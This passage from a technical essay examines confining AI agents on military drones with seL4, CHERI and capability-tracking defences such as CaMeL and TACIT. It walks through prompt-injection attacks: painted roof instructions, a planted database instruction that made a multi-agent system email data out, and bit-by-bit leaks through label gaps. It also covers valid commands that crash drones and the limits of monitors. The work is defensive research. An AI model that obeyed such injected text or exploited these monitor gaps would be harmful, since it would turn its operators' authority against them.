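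The checker, supervisor and weapon controller are additions to the HACMS layout. On the helicopter, the mission manager itself checked the data from the camera's virtual machine. A separate checker is safer here because an attacker who exploits a flaw in the code that reads the agent's messages still has no direct access to the flight link.

Linux holds no seL4 capabilities. Each virtual machine has a virtual machine monitor, a program that gives Linux its virtual devices and holds the capabilities those devices need. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* explains that a faulty monitor can bring down its own virtual machine but not the rest of the system, because seL4 restricts the monitor as well as Linux. An attacker who controls Linux might also take over the monitor, so the designer should count every capability the monitor holds as part of the agent's authority.

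This design gives up one of the HACMS requirements for the quadcopter, that untrusted payload software must not influence how the aircraft flies, because an agent that proposes waypoints is there to influence the flight. The designer can only ensure that this influence passes through the checker, so the checker has to work correctly. The HACMS method is strongest when the layout alone enforces a property, and it helps less when the property depends on many or large trusted components. The checker should therefore be small enough to verify.

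### An accepted proposal

Suppose the operator has asked the agent to follow a lorry, and the lorry turns north.

1. The camera component writes a new frame to the video buffer. The agent can read this memory but can't write to it.
2. The model recognises the lorry and chooses a tool that proposes a waypoint 400 metres to the north.
3. The tool passes three numbers (latitude, longitude and altitude) to a virtual device, and the monitor sends them to the checker using Call.
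4. The kernel finds the capability, confirms that it allows sending, and copies the numbers to the checker with the agent's badge.
5. The checker confirms that the message has the right length, that the point is inside the operator's permitted area and within two kilometres of the aircraft, and that the altitude is safe. It also refuses more than one proposal every five seconds.
6. The checker sends the waypoint to the mission manager, which adds it to the route, and tells the agent that it accepted the proposal.

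Because the kernel copies the message, the agent can't change the numbers after the checker has approved them. If the two shared a writable buffer, the checker would have to copy the numbers before checking them.

The kernel's part in confining an agent takes very little time. *safeL4* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2027) reports that one access to a kernel object in seL4 took 379 processor cycles on a Raspberry Pi 3B+, which is less than a third of a microsecond at the board's speed of 1.4 GHz. Passing a message takes longer, but still far less time than running the model.

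None of these checks can establish that the agent is following the right lorry. The next section deals with harm of that kind.

### An attempt to reach the flight computer

Suppose someone has painted instructions on a roof, and the model reads them in the video and follows them. It writes a program that exploits a flaw in Linux and takes control of the whole virtual machine on the attacker's behalf. The red team on the Little Bird started from a similar position when the researchers gave them root access.

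The program looks for a device on the flight computer's network and finds none, because the monitor never gave Linux one. It then tries to write to the physical address of the network hardware. seL4 controls a second layer of address translation beneath the one that Linux manages, and that layer has no entry for the hardware, so the processor blocks the write. If the program takes over the monitor, it can try other capability slots, but none gives access to the flight link, the keys or the weapon controller.

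The agent can still send messages to the checker. The checker treats every message as three numbers, so a flight command disguised as a proposal would have no effect unless the checker's code had a flaw. An attacker who exploited such a flaw might take over the checker and send the mission manager waypoints outside the permitted area. A geofence on the flight computer, like the one in HACMS, would then be the remaining limit on where the aircraft could go. The attacker would still not have the keys or any way to release a weapon.

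### The operator withdraws the agent's authority

Like the manager in the earlier camera example, the supervisor kept the badged capability behind the agent's copy, so it can withdraw the agent's access alone:

1. The operator sends an order by radio. The encryption component authenticates it and passes it to the supervisor.
2. The supervisor revokes the badged capability, and the kernel deletes the agent's copy.
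3. The supervisor cancels any proposal still waiting at the checker's endpoint.
4. It tells the mission manager to delete the agent's remaining waypoints and circle until the operator sends a new route.

The mission manager also has to refuse further waypoints from the checker, which may have been halfway through approving one when the order arrived.

An enemy could jam the radio to block the order to revoke the agent's capability. The supervisor could therefore revoke it automatically unless the operator renews it every few minutes. But jamming would then end the agent's part in the mission, and a commander may want an agent on board precisely because the drone will lose contact. Using seL4 or CHERI does not resolve this tradeoff.

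Stopping the whole virtual machine would be simpler, and more practical with Microkit, but restarting it means loading the model again. To restore a revoked capability without a restart, the supervisor needs a capability for the monitor's CNode. That would let it give the agent anything the supervisor holds, so the designer would have to verify the supervisor as carefully as the checker.

### Dividing the agent's software with CHERI

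seL4 treats everything in the agent's virtual machine as one component, so a flaw in the code that decodes video exposes the tool that sends proposals. Most agent software does little to prevent this. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found no deliberate isolation between tools in the agents it studied, so a faulty or malicious tool could influence the tools that ran after it. The paper proposes giving each tool call only the data it needs, with explicit inputs and outputs.

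CHERI could enforce this for data in memory. The agent's software might have these compartments:

- **Video decoder:** It can read one compressed frame and write to one output buffer.
- **Map plugin from an outside supplier:** It can read the map data and return an answer.
- **Proposal tool:** It alone has a capability for the virtual device that leads to the checker.
- **Model software:** It can read the decoded image and call the other compartments at their entry points.

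If a malformed frame lets an attacker take over the decoder, they can falsify the picture but can't send a proposal themselves. Putting each tool in its own process or virtual machine would give similar separation, but every call between them would be slower. Chisnall's *Adopting Memory-Safety and Fine-Grained Compartmentalisation with CHERI* presents compartments as a lighter replacement for that arrangement. *Enabling Security on the Edge* (2025) applies the same idea to networking software, with the compartments in a single address space.

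Engineers would have to adapt existing code to get these benefits. The code runs on a CHERI processor as it is, but LWN points out that it gains no protection while it still uses ordinary addresses. Compartments can also leak, so seL4 remains the outer barrier. Guzairov and colleagues describe how capabilities left behind on the stack or heap can lead an attacker to further capabilities.

CHERI also can't separate pieces of text once they reach the model, and Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) note that language models cannot reliably distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted input. If the decoder correctly passes on a picture of the painted roof, the model may still follow the words painted there and call the proposal tool through its proper entry point, using only legitimate memory accesses.

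### Accelerators and direct memory access

The design so far assumes that the model runs on the mission computer's processor, but large models need an accelerator, usually a graphics processor (GPU). A GPU has a very large driver and direct memory access. An attacker who controlled the driver could use that access to overwrite seL4 unless an IOMMU prevented it.

Potanin (2026), in *seL4, Microkit, and Alpine Linux on the Jetson AGX Orin Devkit*, shows how easily this problem arises. The Jetson is an Nvidia board with twelve Arm cores and a GPU, suited to robots and drones. Potanin first gave a Linux virtual machine direct control of the board's network hardware. This worked without configuring the IOMMU, because by default the IOMMU let that hardware's requests through unchecked. Linux could therefore make the network hardware write to any physical address, including those used by the seL4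 kernel.

Potanin fixed this by writing a network driver of about 1,700 lines and running it as a separate trusted component. Linux now has only a virtual network card and can't direct any hardware to access memory outside its own. Doing the same for the GPU would be hard because its driver is much larger. In April 2026, the standard Linux kernel had no driver for this GPU. Nvidia's own version of Linux started in a virtual machine on seL4 and loaded its GPU driver, but the driver was not yet controlling the hardware. Potanin plans to give that virtual machine direct access to the GPU, so the safety of this setup will depend on the IOMMU.

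The seL4 proofs don't yet cover that protection. Researchers at UNSW are working on what the seL4 Foundation calls a "clean model" for IOMMU support. According to Xu and colleagues, most of the research operating systems they list also have to trust devices with direct memory access and the drivers that control them.

Linux is further ahead with GPUs. *NVIDIA Jetson Orin GPU Passthrough to gpu-vm*, from the documentation for the security-focused platform Ghaf, explains how to give a Jetson Orin's GPU to a virtual machine. But the host runs Linux, so the designer has to trust the whole Linux kernel.

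For a military drone, it would be safer to put the model and its GPU on a separate board. The board would connect to the mission computer by Ethernet or a serial cable rather than as an expansion card, which could have direct memory access. This extends the HACMS division between the mission and flight computers. seL4 would then treat the board much like the radio, as a source of possibly hostile messages. seL4 could not control what happened on the board, so the designer should not connect it to a radio or anything else the agent could misuse.

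Cohesix, an open-source system built on seL4, also keeps the GPU outside seL4. According to Cohesix's *GPU NODES*, programs on seL4 can request a lease on a GPU, with a set amount of memory and a time limit, but Nvidia's software and the AI models run on a separate host. The host also schedules the work, so seL4 controls which programs can request the GPU but not what the GPU does. The developers still list enforcement of the time limits as future work. Cohesix is the closest published case to an AI agent on seL4, although it manages AI models and doesn't confine an agent.

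### When the model is in a data centre

The largest models won't fit on a drone. If the model runs in a remote data centre, the software in the drone's virtual machine only sends video and carries out the tool calls that come back. seL4 can limit that software as before, but it has no control over the computer that makes the decisions.

An agent also needs more authority if its model runs remotely. The agent in the table cannot send video off the aircraft, but an agent with a remote model must be able to. The designer could let it send video only through the encryption component, which would encrypt the video for one particular server. The drone would then depend on the server's operator to keep the video secret and use the right model.

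Confidential computing can reduce this dependence. The processor encrypts a program's memory so that the data centre's operators can't read it. Through remote attestation, it can also produce a signed report of which software it started. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) surveys these methods for AI agents, including ways to protect data moving between a processor and a GPU. seL4 could be used with these methods too. According to the seL4 Foundation, researchers at Fraunhofer AISEC, a German institute, have run seL4 inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD hardware and in 2026 were adding remote attestation. Attestation could show that the expected model is running, but not that the model will ignore instructions on a roof.

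seL4 and CHERI capabilities don't work across a network. An seL4 capability is an entry in one kernel's table, and a CHERI capability loses its tag when a program sends its bytes by radio. If the agent needs a camera on another aircraft, it has to present a cryptographic token instead, which is a message signed by someone the other aircraft trusts. The token lists the holder, the resource, the permitted operations and an expiry time. An attacker can't forge it without the signing key.

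Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, describe such a scheme. Each agent has a signed identity card that sets the most it may ever do. Let S be that set of permissions. When a parent agent delegates a task to a child, the child's card must satisfy:

S(child) ⊆ S(parent)

When agents A and B from different organisations work together, the token for their session can cover only what both cards allow:

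S(session) ⊆ S(A) ∩ S(B)

The first rule is again attenuation, enforced here by a signature rather than a kernel's table or a processor's tag. Revoking a parent's card also revokes the cards of all its descendants. A trusted service outside the agent holds the private keys, so the agent can't copy them even if it follows an attacker's instructions. On the drone, the encryption component could provide this service.

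Revocation is harder than on a single machine because revocation notices must reach every computer that accepts the tokens. A drone that has lost contact may keep accepting a token after its issuer has revoked it. Short expiry times limit how long this can last, but they also cut off legitimate agents that can't make contact to renew their tokens.

### When the task changes

An agent is useful partly because it can take on tasks that nobody planned. Partway through a flight, the operator might want it to use an infrared sensor or relay messages for another unit. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* warns that the HACMS method becomes less effective if a system's architecture (its components and channels) changes while the system runs.

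One solution is to include every channel the agent might need and let the supervisor turn each one on or off. A reviewer can still see the agent's maximum authority before take-off. But the more tasks the designer allows for, the larger that maximum becomes.

Carrels, a prototype that the US Air Force Research Laboratory has funded since April 2025, is more flexible. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Carrels*, the system has a fixed number of empty containers, and an operator can load a program into one while the system runs. Each program comes with a signed list of the services it may use, such as a particular sensor. When the program ends, the container becomes empty again. The agent could therefore start each new task in an empty container with a new list. By September 2026 the developers had preliminary performance results. Trustworthy Systems also plans to let Microkit components start,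 stop and load while the system runs, and eventually to let the connections between them change.

This flexibility weakens what seL4's authority confinement theorem can say about the agent. The theorem needs one policy that covers the system's whole future. If a container might receive any of the signed lists P₁ to Pₙ, the policy has to allow:

P = P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ … ∪ Pₙ

The theorem then guarantees only that the container never exceeds all the lists combined. To keep it within the current list, the designer must rely on the software that checks signatures and loads programs. The Carrels developers want this trusted software to be simple enough to verify.

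The agent's memory causes a further problem. Suppose the agent has a capability for the camera during one task and a capability for the radio during the next. It never holds both at once, but if it keeps the images in memory, it can send them later. Erasing its memory between tasks would prevent this, but the agent would also lose what it had learned about the mission.

A person or program also has to decide when the agent gets new authority. If a program grants every request, an attacker who deceives the agent can choose what authority the agent receives. The operator could instead review each request, if the drone is in contact and the operator has time.

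### Proposed operating systems for agents

Several groups have recently designed operating systems, or similar software layers, for AI agents. The three designs below use capability security to very different degrees, and only one has test results from running code.

| Design | What its designers present | What enforces the limits |
|---|---|---|
| AgenticOS | A proposal without an implementation | A small kernel modelled on seL4, with CHERI as one option for containing the agent |
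| AgentKernel | An architecture, with formal proofs left for later | Checks inside an ordinary Linux kernel |
| Agent libOS | Running code with test results | A Python program on an ordinary operating system |

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the drone design. Before an agent starts, it must submit a manifest listing the files, network addresses and tools its task requires. The system then builds an interface with only those operations, so if the manifest doesn't mention the network, the agent's software contains no function for using it. A gateway keeps all passwords and keys and performs the agent's approved requests, as the encryption component does on the drone. An agent may help write new tools, but it can't use one until the tool has passed a review and someone has signed it.

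The small kernel in AgenticOS would only keep agents apart. A larger layer above it would decide whether each request fits the manifest, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this layer is more complicated than the kernel. Its rules would also be harder to write than those for the drone's checker, because "summarise this project" is much harder to define exactly than a permitted area on a map. Zhao and colleagues also name faults in the control of direct memory access as a remaining risk, and recommend an IOMMU and verification like seL4's.

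AgentKernel keeps the Linux kernel and uses eBPF, a feature for loading small programs into it, to check what each tool does. Before a tool runs, a trusted program installs a list of the files and network addresses the tool may use, and the same list applies to any process the tool starts. Zou and colleagues assume that the Linux kernel is secure, but an attacker who exploited a serious flaw in it could switch off the checks. In the drone design, seL4 is there to contain that kind of attacker.

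Among these systems, only *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) has measured results. Its principle is that changing what an agent can ask for does not change what it is allowed to affect. For example, an agent can write itself a new tool, but the tool has no more authority than the agent already had. Each request needs a capability and must also fit the limits of the current task, stay within a budget, and be allowed by a fixed rule or a human's decision.

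In Zhang's tests, the system completed all 33 tasks safely. Zhang reports 0 out of 119 for both unauthorised effects and wrongful refusals, and observed no safety failures in 12 separate runs with a real AI model. These are good results for a prototype, but they come from the designer's own tests, not from a red team. Zhang says the system is not a substitute for kernel isolation, because it has to trust Python and the underlying operating system.

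Agent libOS could run inside the drone's virtual machine, where it would control access more finely than seL4 can, for example by restricting which files each tool may read. An attacker who compromised Agent libOS and then Linux would still have access only to the video and the channel to the checker.

For now, people mostly isolate agents with tools built for Linux. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, Perot and Chen (2026) put three agents in separate sandboxes and the AI models in another. They used gVisor, which handles most of a program's requests itself so that fewer reach the Linux kernel. The arrangement resembles the drone design, and engineers could reproduce much of it with virtual machines on seL4. The sandbox with the models would be the hardest to move because it is the one that needs the GPU.

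## What harm can a confined agent still do?

An agent that seL4 and CHERI confine perfectly can still do harm with the authority its designers gave it. On the HACMS aircraft, Cofer and colleagues treated every command from an authorised user as legitimate, and an agent with permission to send commands takes that user's place. The kernel cannot distinguish a correct command from one caused by the model's mistake or by an attacker who has deceived the model.

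### Valid commands that crash a drone

Amorim and colleagues studied this problem on drones without AI. They assumed that an attacker had broken into some of the drone's software and had also taken over the ground station, which let the attacker send correctly authenticated commands. In what they call a stealthy attack, each command looks harmless and follows the protocol, but the drone fails when it executes the command. Their examples use MAVLink, a common drone protocol with more than 300 commands.

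One example is changing a drone's settings in flight. PX4, a widely used autopilot, accepts any maximum pitch rate up to 1,800 degrees per second, and the default is 220. Earlier researchers found that a maximum of 221 could crash the drone if two other settings were high. Another example is opening the drone's parachute during a climb. The documentation for ArduPilot, another autopilot, lists the conditions for opening the parachute, but the software doesn't check them.

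The last example involves waypoints, which a ground station sends after first sending their number. Some software behaves badly if a different number arrives. In one reported incident, a pilot accidentally sent waypoints twice, and the drone later abandoned its second mission and went back to flying the first.

Amorim and colleagues put the network software and the flight software in separate Linux virtual machines on seL4 and added a monitor, DATUM, that checks each command before the autopilot receives it. seL4 prevents an attacker in the network software from bypassing the monitor. DATUM checks conditions that seL4 can't, such as whether the drone is climbing when someone orders the parachute to open.

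In a simulation on a course of 25 waypoints, the monitor detected all three attacks and delayed messages by about a quarter of a millisecond. Dividing the software between virtual machines caused a longer delay, at least on PX4, where it rose from 1.0 to 6.7 milliseconds, but the drone remained controllable.

The monitor had rules written for these three attacks, so the test doesn't show how it would handle one that nobody had anticipated. Even a known attack can be hard to write a rule for. The paper's example limit on the pitch rate is the product of three other settings, so the permitted rate rises as they increase, although the crash happened when two of them were high. One of the three is zero by default, which would make the limit zero too.

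A rule can also forbid something useful. Amorim and colleagues point out that a skilled pilot might open the parachute at a moment the rule forbids, to slow the drone and avoid a head-on crash. Cofer and colleagues had a similar reason for not restricting military operators. A designer could still apply the monitor to an agent's commands but not to the operator's.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

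In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program run and stopping it before it breaks one. Basin (2012) summarises the two main conditions: the program's actions must be enough to determine whether it has followed the rule, and a violation must happen at a definite point in the run.

The second condition can be written mathematically. Let σ be a run of the program, meaning the sequence of its actions, and let P(σ) mean that the run obeys the rule. The condition is:

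if P(σ) is false, then σ has a finite beginning τ such that P(τρ) is false for every continuation ρ

Every run that breaks the rule reaches a point after which nothing the program does can undo the violation. Computer scientists call such a rule a safety property, even if it has nothing to do with danger.

| Rule for the agent | Can a monitor enforce it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never fly outside this box | Yes, with a margin for wind and braking | The aircraft's position and the proposed waypoint are enough to decide |
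| Never open the parachute while climbing | Yes | The altitude readings are enough to decide |
| Send nothing after reading the secret map | Yes | The order of the two actions is enough to decide |
| Return to base eventually | No | However long the agent delays, it could still return later |
| Reveal nothing about the secret map | No | It depends on what the agent would have sent if the map had been different |
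| Never misidentify a target | No | The agent's actions don't show what the target really is |

A designer can sometimes replace an unenforceable rule with a similar one that a monitor can enforce. "Return to base eventually" could become "return within 90 minutes". But stopping the agent at the deadline would not bring the aircraft home, so the monitor would also need the ability to fly it there. Basin notes that Ligatti and others have studied monitors that can add or suppress actions as well as stop a program. "Reveal nothing about the secret map" could become the stricter rule "send nothing after reading the secret map", which would also block messages unrelated to the map.

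"Never misidentify a target" is harder to replace. A misidentification happens at a definite moment, but the monitor can't detect it. Suppose the agent reports that the lorry at a certain position is the one the operator wants. The message is the same whether or not it is true. A monitor that could tell the difference would have to be better than the agent at recognising lorries, in which case the designer would do better to use it in place of the agent. A second AI model could catch some mistakes, but it would also make mistakes, perhaps on the same images.

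A designer can enforce limits on the consequences of the agent's actions, such as where the aircraft may go or who must approve a strike. Approval helps less if the operator relies on the agent's report. In the drone design from the previous section, the agent has no capability that leads to the weapon controller, but if it also marked targets on the operator's screen, it could still cause a strike on the wrong target by marking it.

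### How an attacker borrows the agent's authority

A deceived agent is a confused deputy, but capabilities don't protect it the way they would have protected Hardy's compiler. An attacker who paints instructions on a roof for the agent to read has no capability to hand over and doesn't need one. The attacker only has to persuade the agent to use the operator's authority for something the operator didn't intend.

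*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* examined four popular agents and found that all of them put trusted instructions and untrusted data into the same model input. The paper recommends treating the model like an ordinary operating system user, whose requests the system has to check.

An agent can also do harm by combining two permissions that are each harmless alone. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may read a private file and send requests to an AI model in the cloud. If the agent puts the file's contents into a request, it leaks them, and a sandbox that checks each action separately will not detect the leak.

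An AI agent on a drone might have one capability to read the camera and another to send status messages to a nearby unit. With both, it could leak camera data through its messages. A designer can prevent this leak by withholding either capability. If the mission requires both, other software has to control what the agent puts in its messages.

### How CaMeL works

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) is the best-known attempt to write such software. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed it after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection. CaMeL builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide an agent between two models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted data.

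Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works:

1. The planning model reads the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no outside data. It writes a short Python program that carries out the request.
2. A special interpreter runs the program.
3. When the program needs to make sense of untrusted data, such as an email, it passes the data to the second model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
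4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it, and updates the labels as the program combines values.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. For example, it can refuse to email private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

CaMeL's designers call the labels "capabilities", but a label describes a piece of data and doesn't give its holder access to anything.

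Suppose an operator asks a drone's agent to follow a lorry and report if it stops. The planning model writes the program before a second model processes the video. Instructions written on a roof could make the second model return a false position, and the drone would follow the wrong thing. But they couldn't make the drone send the video to an enemy, because the program has no step that does this.

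### What CaMeL costs

Researchers usually test CaMeL on *AgentDojo*, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks, such as managing email or making bank payments, and 629 attack cases. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as performing tasks about as well as an undefended agent. Later tests by other researchers found a larger drop in performance, and its size depended heavily on the model.

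Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents, one of which assigned work to the others. This hardly changed how difficult the tasks were. They then compared the system with and without CaMeL in each agent.

| Model | Tasks solved without CaMeL | Tasks solved with CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, excluding tasks it refused | 91.1% | 84.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
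| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

The newest models lost much less than the older ones, probably because they are better at writing a complete program in advance. Even without CaMeL, they resisted nearly all the attacks. But CaMeL may still be necessary, because these attacks were fixed. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large competition in which people who could adapt their attacks succeeded against every leading model.

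These tests left out CaMeL's policy checks. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5.2, and CaMeL solved 67% of them without the checks and 38% with them. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, tested CaMeL on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL solved only 29 of the 97 tasks.

Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined occurred because the planning model had to write its program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can open an email, find that it needs another tool, and use that tool, but a CaMeL agent can take only the steps already in its program. Some programs also continued with the wrong data. When one agent couldn't find records for the equipment or dates in the request, it returned records for similar equipment or dates, and the program used them without detecting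 the mismatch. A drone's program could make it follow the wrong lorry in the same way, even with no attacker involved.

CaMeL also takes more time and computing, though estimates vary widely. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the model had to process and generate a little under three times as much text for the median task. *AttriGuard* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, measured an average of 165 seconds per task for CaMeL with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 11 seconds for an undefended agent. A lorry at 60 kilometres per hour covers more than two and a half kilometres in 165 seconds. A drone would probably need much of the extra time and computing only when the planning model writes the program, which happens once at the start and again each time the operator changes the task.

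### Whose instructions CaMeL trusts

CaMeL trusts the user's request, much as HACMS trusted an authorised user's commands. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, object that an attacker can trick a user into giving the agent a harmful request, for example through phishing. They suggest screening requests for suspicious phrases and links. Screening might catch careless attacks, but it relies on the kind of guesswork that CaMeL was meant to avoid.

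The problem is worse when agents give each other instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants to email the data to an outside address. They then asked the system to send a summary of the applicants over Slack. The database agent and the coordinating agent both handled the planted text as untrusted data. But the coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker.

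The third agent was allowed to send email, so a check on its permissions would not have stopped it. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove more generally that protecting each agent separately doesn't protect the system if a tool can return untrusted data and agents are free to use a tool's results in requests to other agents.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into instructions and data. The interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instructions, and the receiving agent's planning model never sees the data. No attack in their tests succeeded against multi-CaMeL, but it usually solved fewer tasks. With GPT-5.5, for instance, the share of tasks solved fell from 73% to 66%. A group of drones whose agents pass tasks to each other would need a similar separation.

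Some user requests require the agent to obey untrusted data. In one AgentDojo task, the agent must pay a bill it finds in a file, and the attack replaces the bill with a false one. The agent can't do the task without trusting the payment details in the file. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL's designers exclude this case from the attacks they try to stop.

A military version might be an order to land beside the marker panels that a ground team laid out. If the enemy lays out identical panels elsewhere, the agent will follow its instructions exactly and land in the wrong place. As with the misidentified target, the software can't check which panels are the right ones.

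Cameras also expose an agent to manipulated images. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that read a computer screen and found that such images could still mislead them, even when extra models checked the images. The attacker can't add a step to the program but can influence which of its existing steps the agent takes.

### Gaps in the tracking

CaMeL's labels also miss some flows of information. Garby and colleagues describe a program that sets a variable, "rich", to true, then changes it to false unless the customer's bank balance is high. The interpreter updates a variable's label only when the program changes the variable. If the balance is high, "rich" doesn't change, so it is still labeled public even though its value now reveals that the balance is high. The program can then send an email if "rich" is true, and no check will stop it.

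CaMeL can also reveal whether its policy blocked an attempt. Ordinary Python code outside the interpreter then retries, and an attacker could repeat this process to learn a secret one bit at a time.

To avoid such gaps, Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. They proved that it has a form of noninterference, the property behind seL4's confidentiality theorem. In this form, secret or untrusted data can't affect results that shouldn't depend on it, except by preventing the program from finishing. The proof, checked with the proof assistant Lean, covers the interpreter that actually runs the agent.

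Their agent solved 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, and across three models attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. Both involved the false bill, and in both the agent had used a feature that lets a program declare untrusted data acceptable. The proof permits such declarations but can't establish whether they are justified. Without that feature the attack failed, but so did some legitimate tasks that depended on a file. The proof also depends on the tools' designer labelling data correctly and putting checks in the right places.

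### Tracking capabilities in the agent's code

TACIT, a system by Odersky and colleagues, checks the agent's program before it runs. The agent must write in Scala, a programming language whose compiler can track which capabilities each piece of code may use. These capabilities are closer to those in seL4 and CHERI, because a program needs to hold one to open a file or contact a network address. The compiler rejects code that uses an undeclared capability.

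TACIT can also let an agent work with a secret without seeing it. It puts the secret in a wrapper named Classified, and the agent can process the contents only with code that holds no capabilities. Such code could count the words in a secret document but couldn't write them to a file or send them anywhere. TACIT puts the result in another wrapper. If the agent tries to print the result, it sees only asterisks, while the user sees the real text. For jobs that need an AI model, such as writing a summary, TACIT sends the wrapped document to a separate, trusted model.

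Odersky and colleagues tested this on a software project with a folder of secrets. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, and added 11 requests in which the user openly asked for secrets or pretended to be someone entitled to them. With the wrapper, neither of the two models revealed a secret in any of the 131 trials. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed no secrets in 98.5% of trials and MiniMax M2.5 revealed none in 91.6%. MiniMax's failures included 8 of the 11 trials in which the user was the attacker.

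CaMeL assumes that the user is honest. TACIT can keep a secret from the agent's model without this assumption, but a dishonest user can still ask for any harmful action that the agent's capabilities permit.

Writing Scala did not make the agents perform much worse. On a benchmark of simulated customer service, three models scored between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points higher with Scala than with ordinary tool calls. On a set of programming problems, MiniMax dropped from 43.3% to 41.7%. The compiler checked a typical program in under a second, and fewer than 8% of the programs in the customer service tests needed another attempt.

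On AgentDojo, one attack out of 1,926 counted as a success, and only because the agent quoted a hotel review that contained the attacker's recommendation. Odersky and colleagues call the share of tasks solved comparable to CaMeL's, but the difference between the two systems varied widely. With o4-mini, TACIT solved 53% of the office tasks, compared with 81% for CaMeL. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT solved 64% of the travel tasks, compared with 1% for CaMeL.

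The tests come from TACIT's designers, and the main one measures the kind of leak that TACIT is built to stop. Odersky and colleagues state that TACIT doesn't prevent the agent from being wrong and doesn't cover timing channels. The compiler's checks don't apply to any outside program the agent is allowed to run. TACIT's protection also depends on trusting the compiler, TACIT's library of about 1,000 lines, the software that runs the compiled code, and the model that sees the secrets.

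### What would carry over to seL4 and CHERI

CaMeL, LLMbda and TACIT run as ordinary software. Their tests did not use seL4 or CHERI, and an attacker who took over the underlying operating system could bypass their checks. On a drone, they could run inside the agent's virtual machine, like Agent libOS, with seL4 as the outer barrier.

A designer could also use seL4 to enforce part of CaMeL's structure. The planning model, the model that reads the video, and the interpreter would each be a separate component. The planning model would have no channel from the camera. The model that reads the video would have a channel only to the interpreter, and only the interpreter could send proposals to the checker. An attacker who exploited a flaw in the video software still could not call a tool. The two models would need separate memory. If they shared a GPU, the designer would have to trust the software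 that kept their data apart.

CaMeL's labels would be harder to move to seL4, because an seL4 badge identifies the capability a program used to send a message, not where the numbers in the message came from. The designer could give the interpreter two capabilities for the checker with different badges, one for waypoints from the operator and one for waypoints based on video. The checker could then apply stricter limits to the video-based waypoints, such as a smaller permitted area. The interpreter would still have to choose the right capability each time, so it would be part of the trusted computing base.

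CHERI's tags have a similar limitation, since they show whether a pointer is valid, not whether data is secret or trustworthy. But CHERI could provide something close to TACIT's wrapper. An agent could hold a sealed capability for a secret image and pass it to another compartment without being able to read the image. That compartment would unseal the capability, process the image and return a sealed capability for the result. If the compartment had no capability for sending or storing data anywhere else, it couldn't leak the image directly. This would work for code in any language, including a supplier's compiled library that TACIT's compiler could not check.

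## What changes when AI systems attack software and write proofs?

AI models can now break into ordinary computer systems in hours, for very little money. This makes the HACMS red team's failure weaker evidence that the rebuilt aircraft were secure. The proofs about seL4 still hold against any attacker, as long as their assumptions are true. AI models can also write proofs, so engineers can verify much more software than before.

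### The UK's hardest simulated network

The UK's AI Security Institute tests how well AI models can attack computers on simulated company networks. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of these attacks, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts against a small, weakly defended network.

The institute then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. In December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into it without human help in every run they completed. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes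 and used about $50 of computing.

The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The result doesn't show that someone using the public version could break into a real company. But these conditions are less artificial for a military platform, because a hostile state with its own model would leave safeguards off, and a drone in flight has nobody aboard to notice an intrusion.

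The models still have limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated "Hard", up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any rated "Elite".

### What the red team's failure is worth now

The Zero Energy result affects how much anyone can conclude from six weeks of work by a human team. It doesn't show that an AI model could break seL4, because Zero Energy imitates an ordinary company network.

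Suppose that before the tests there was a 50% chance that the rebuilt helicopter contained a mistake an attacker could exploit, and that the red team had a 60% chance of finding such a mistake. After they failed, the chance that there was one would be:

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29%

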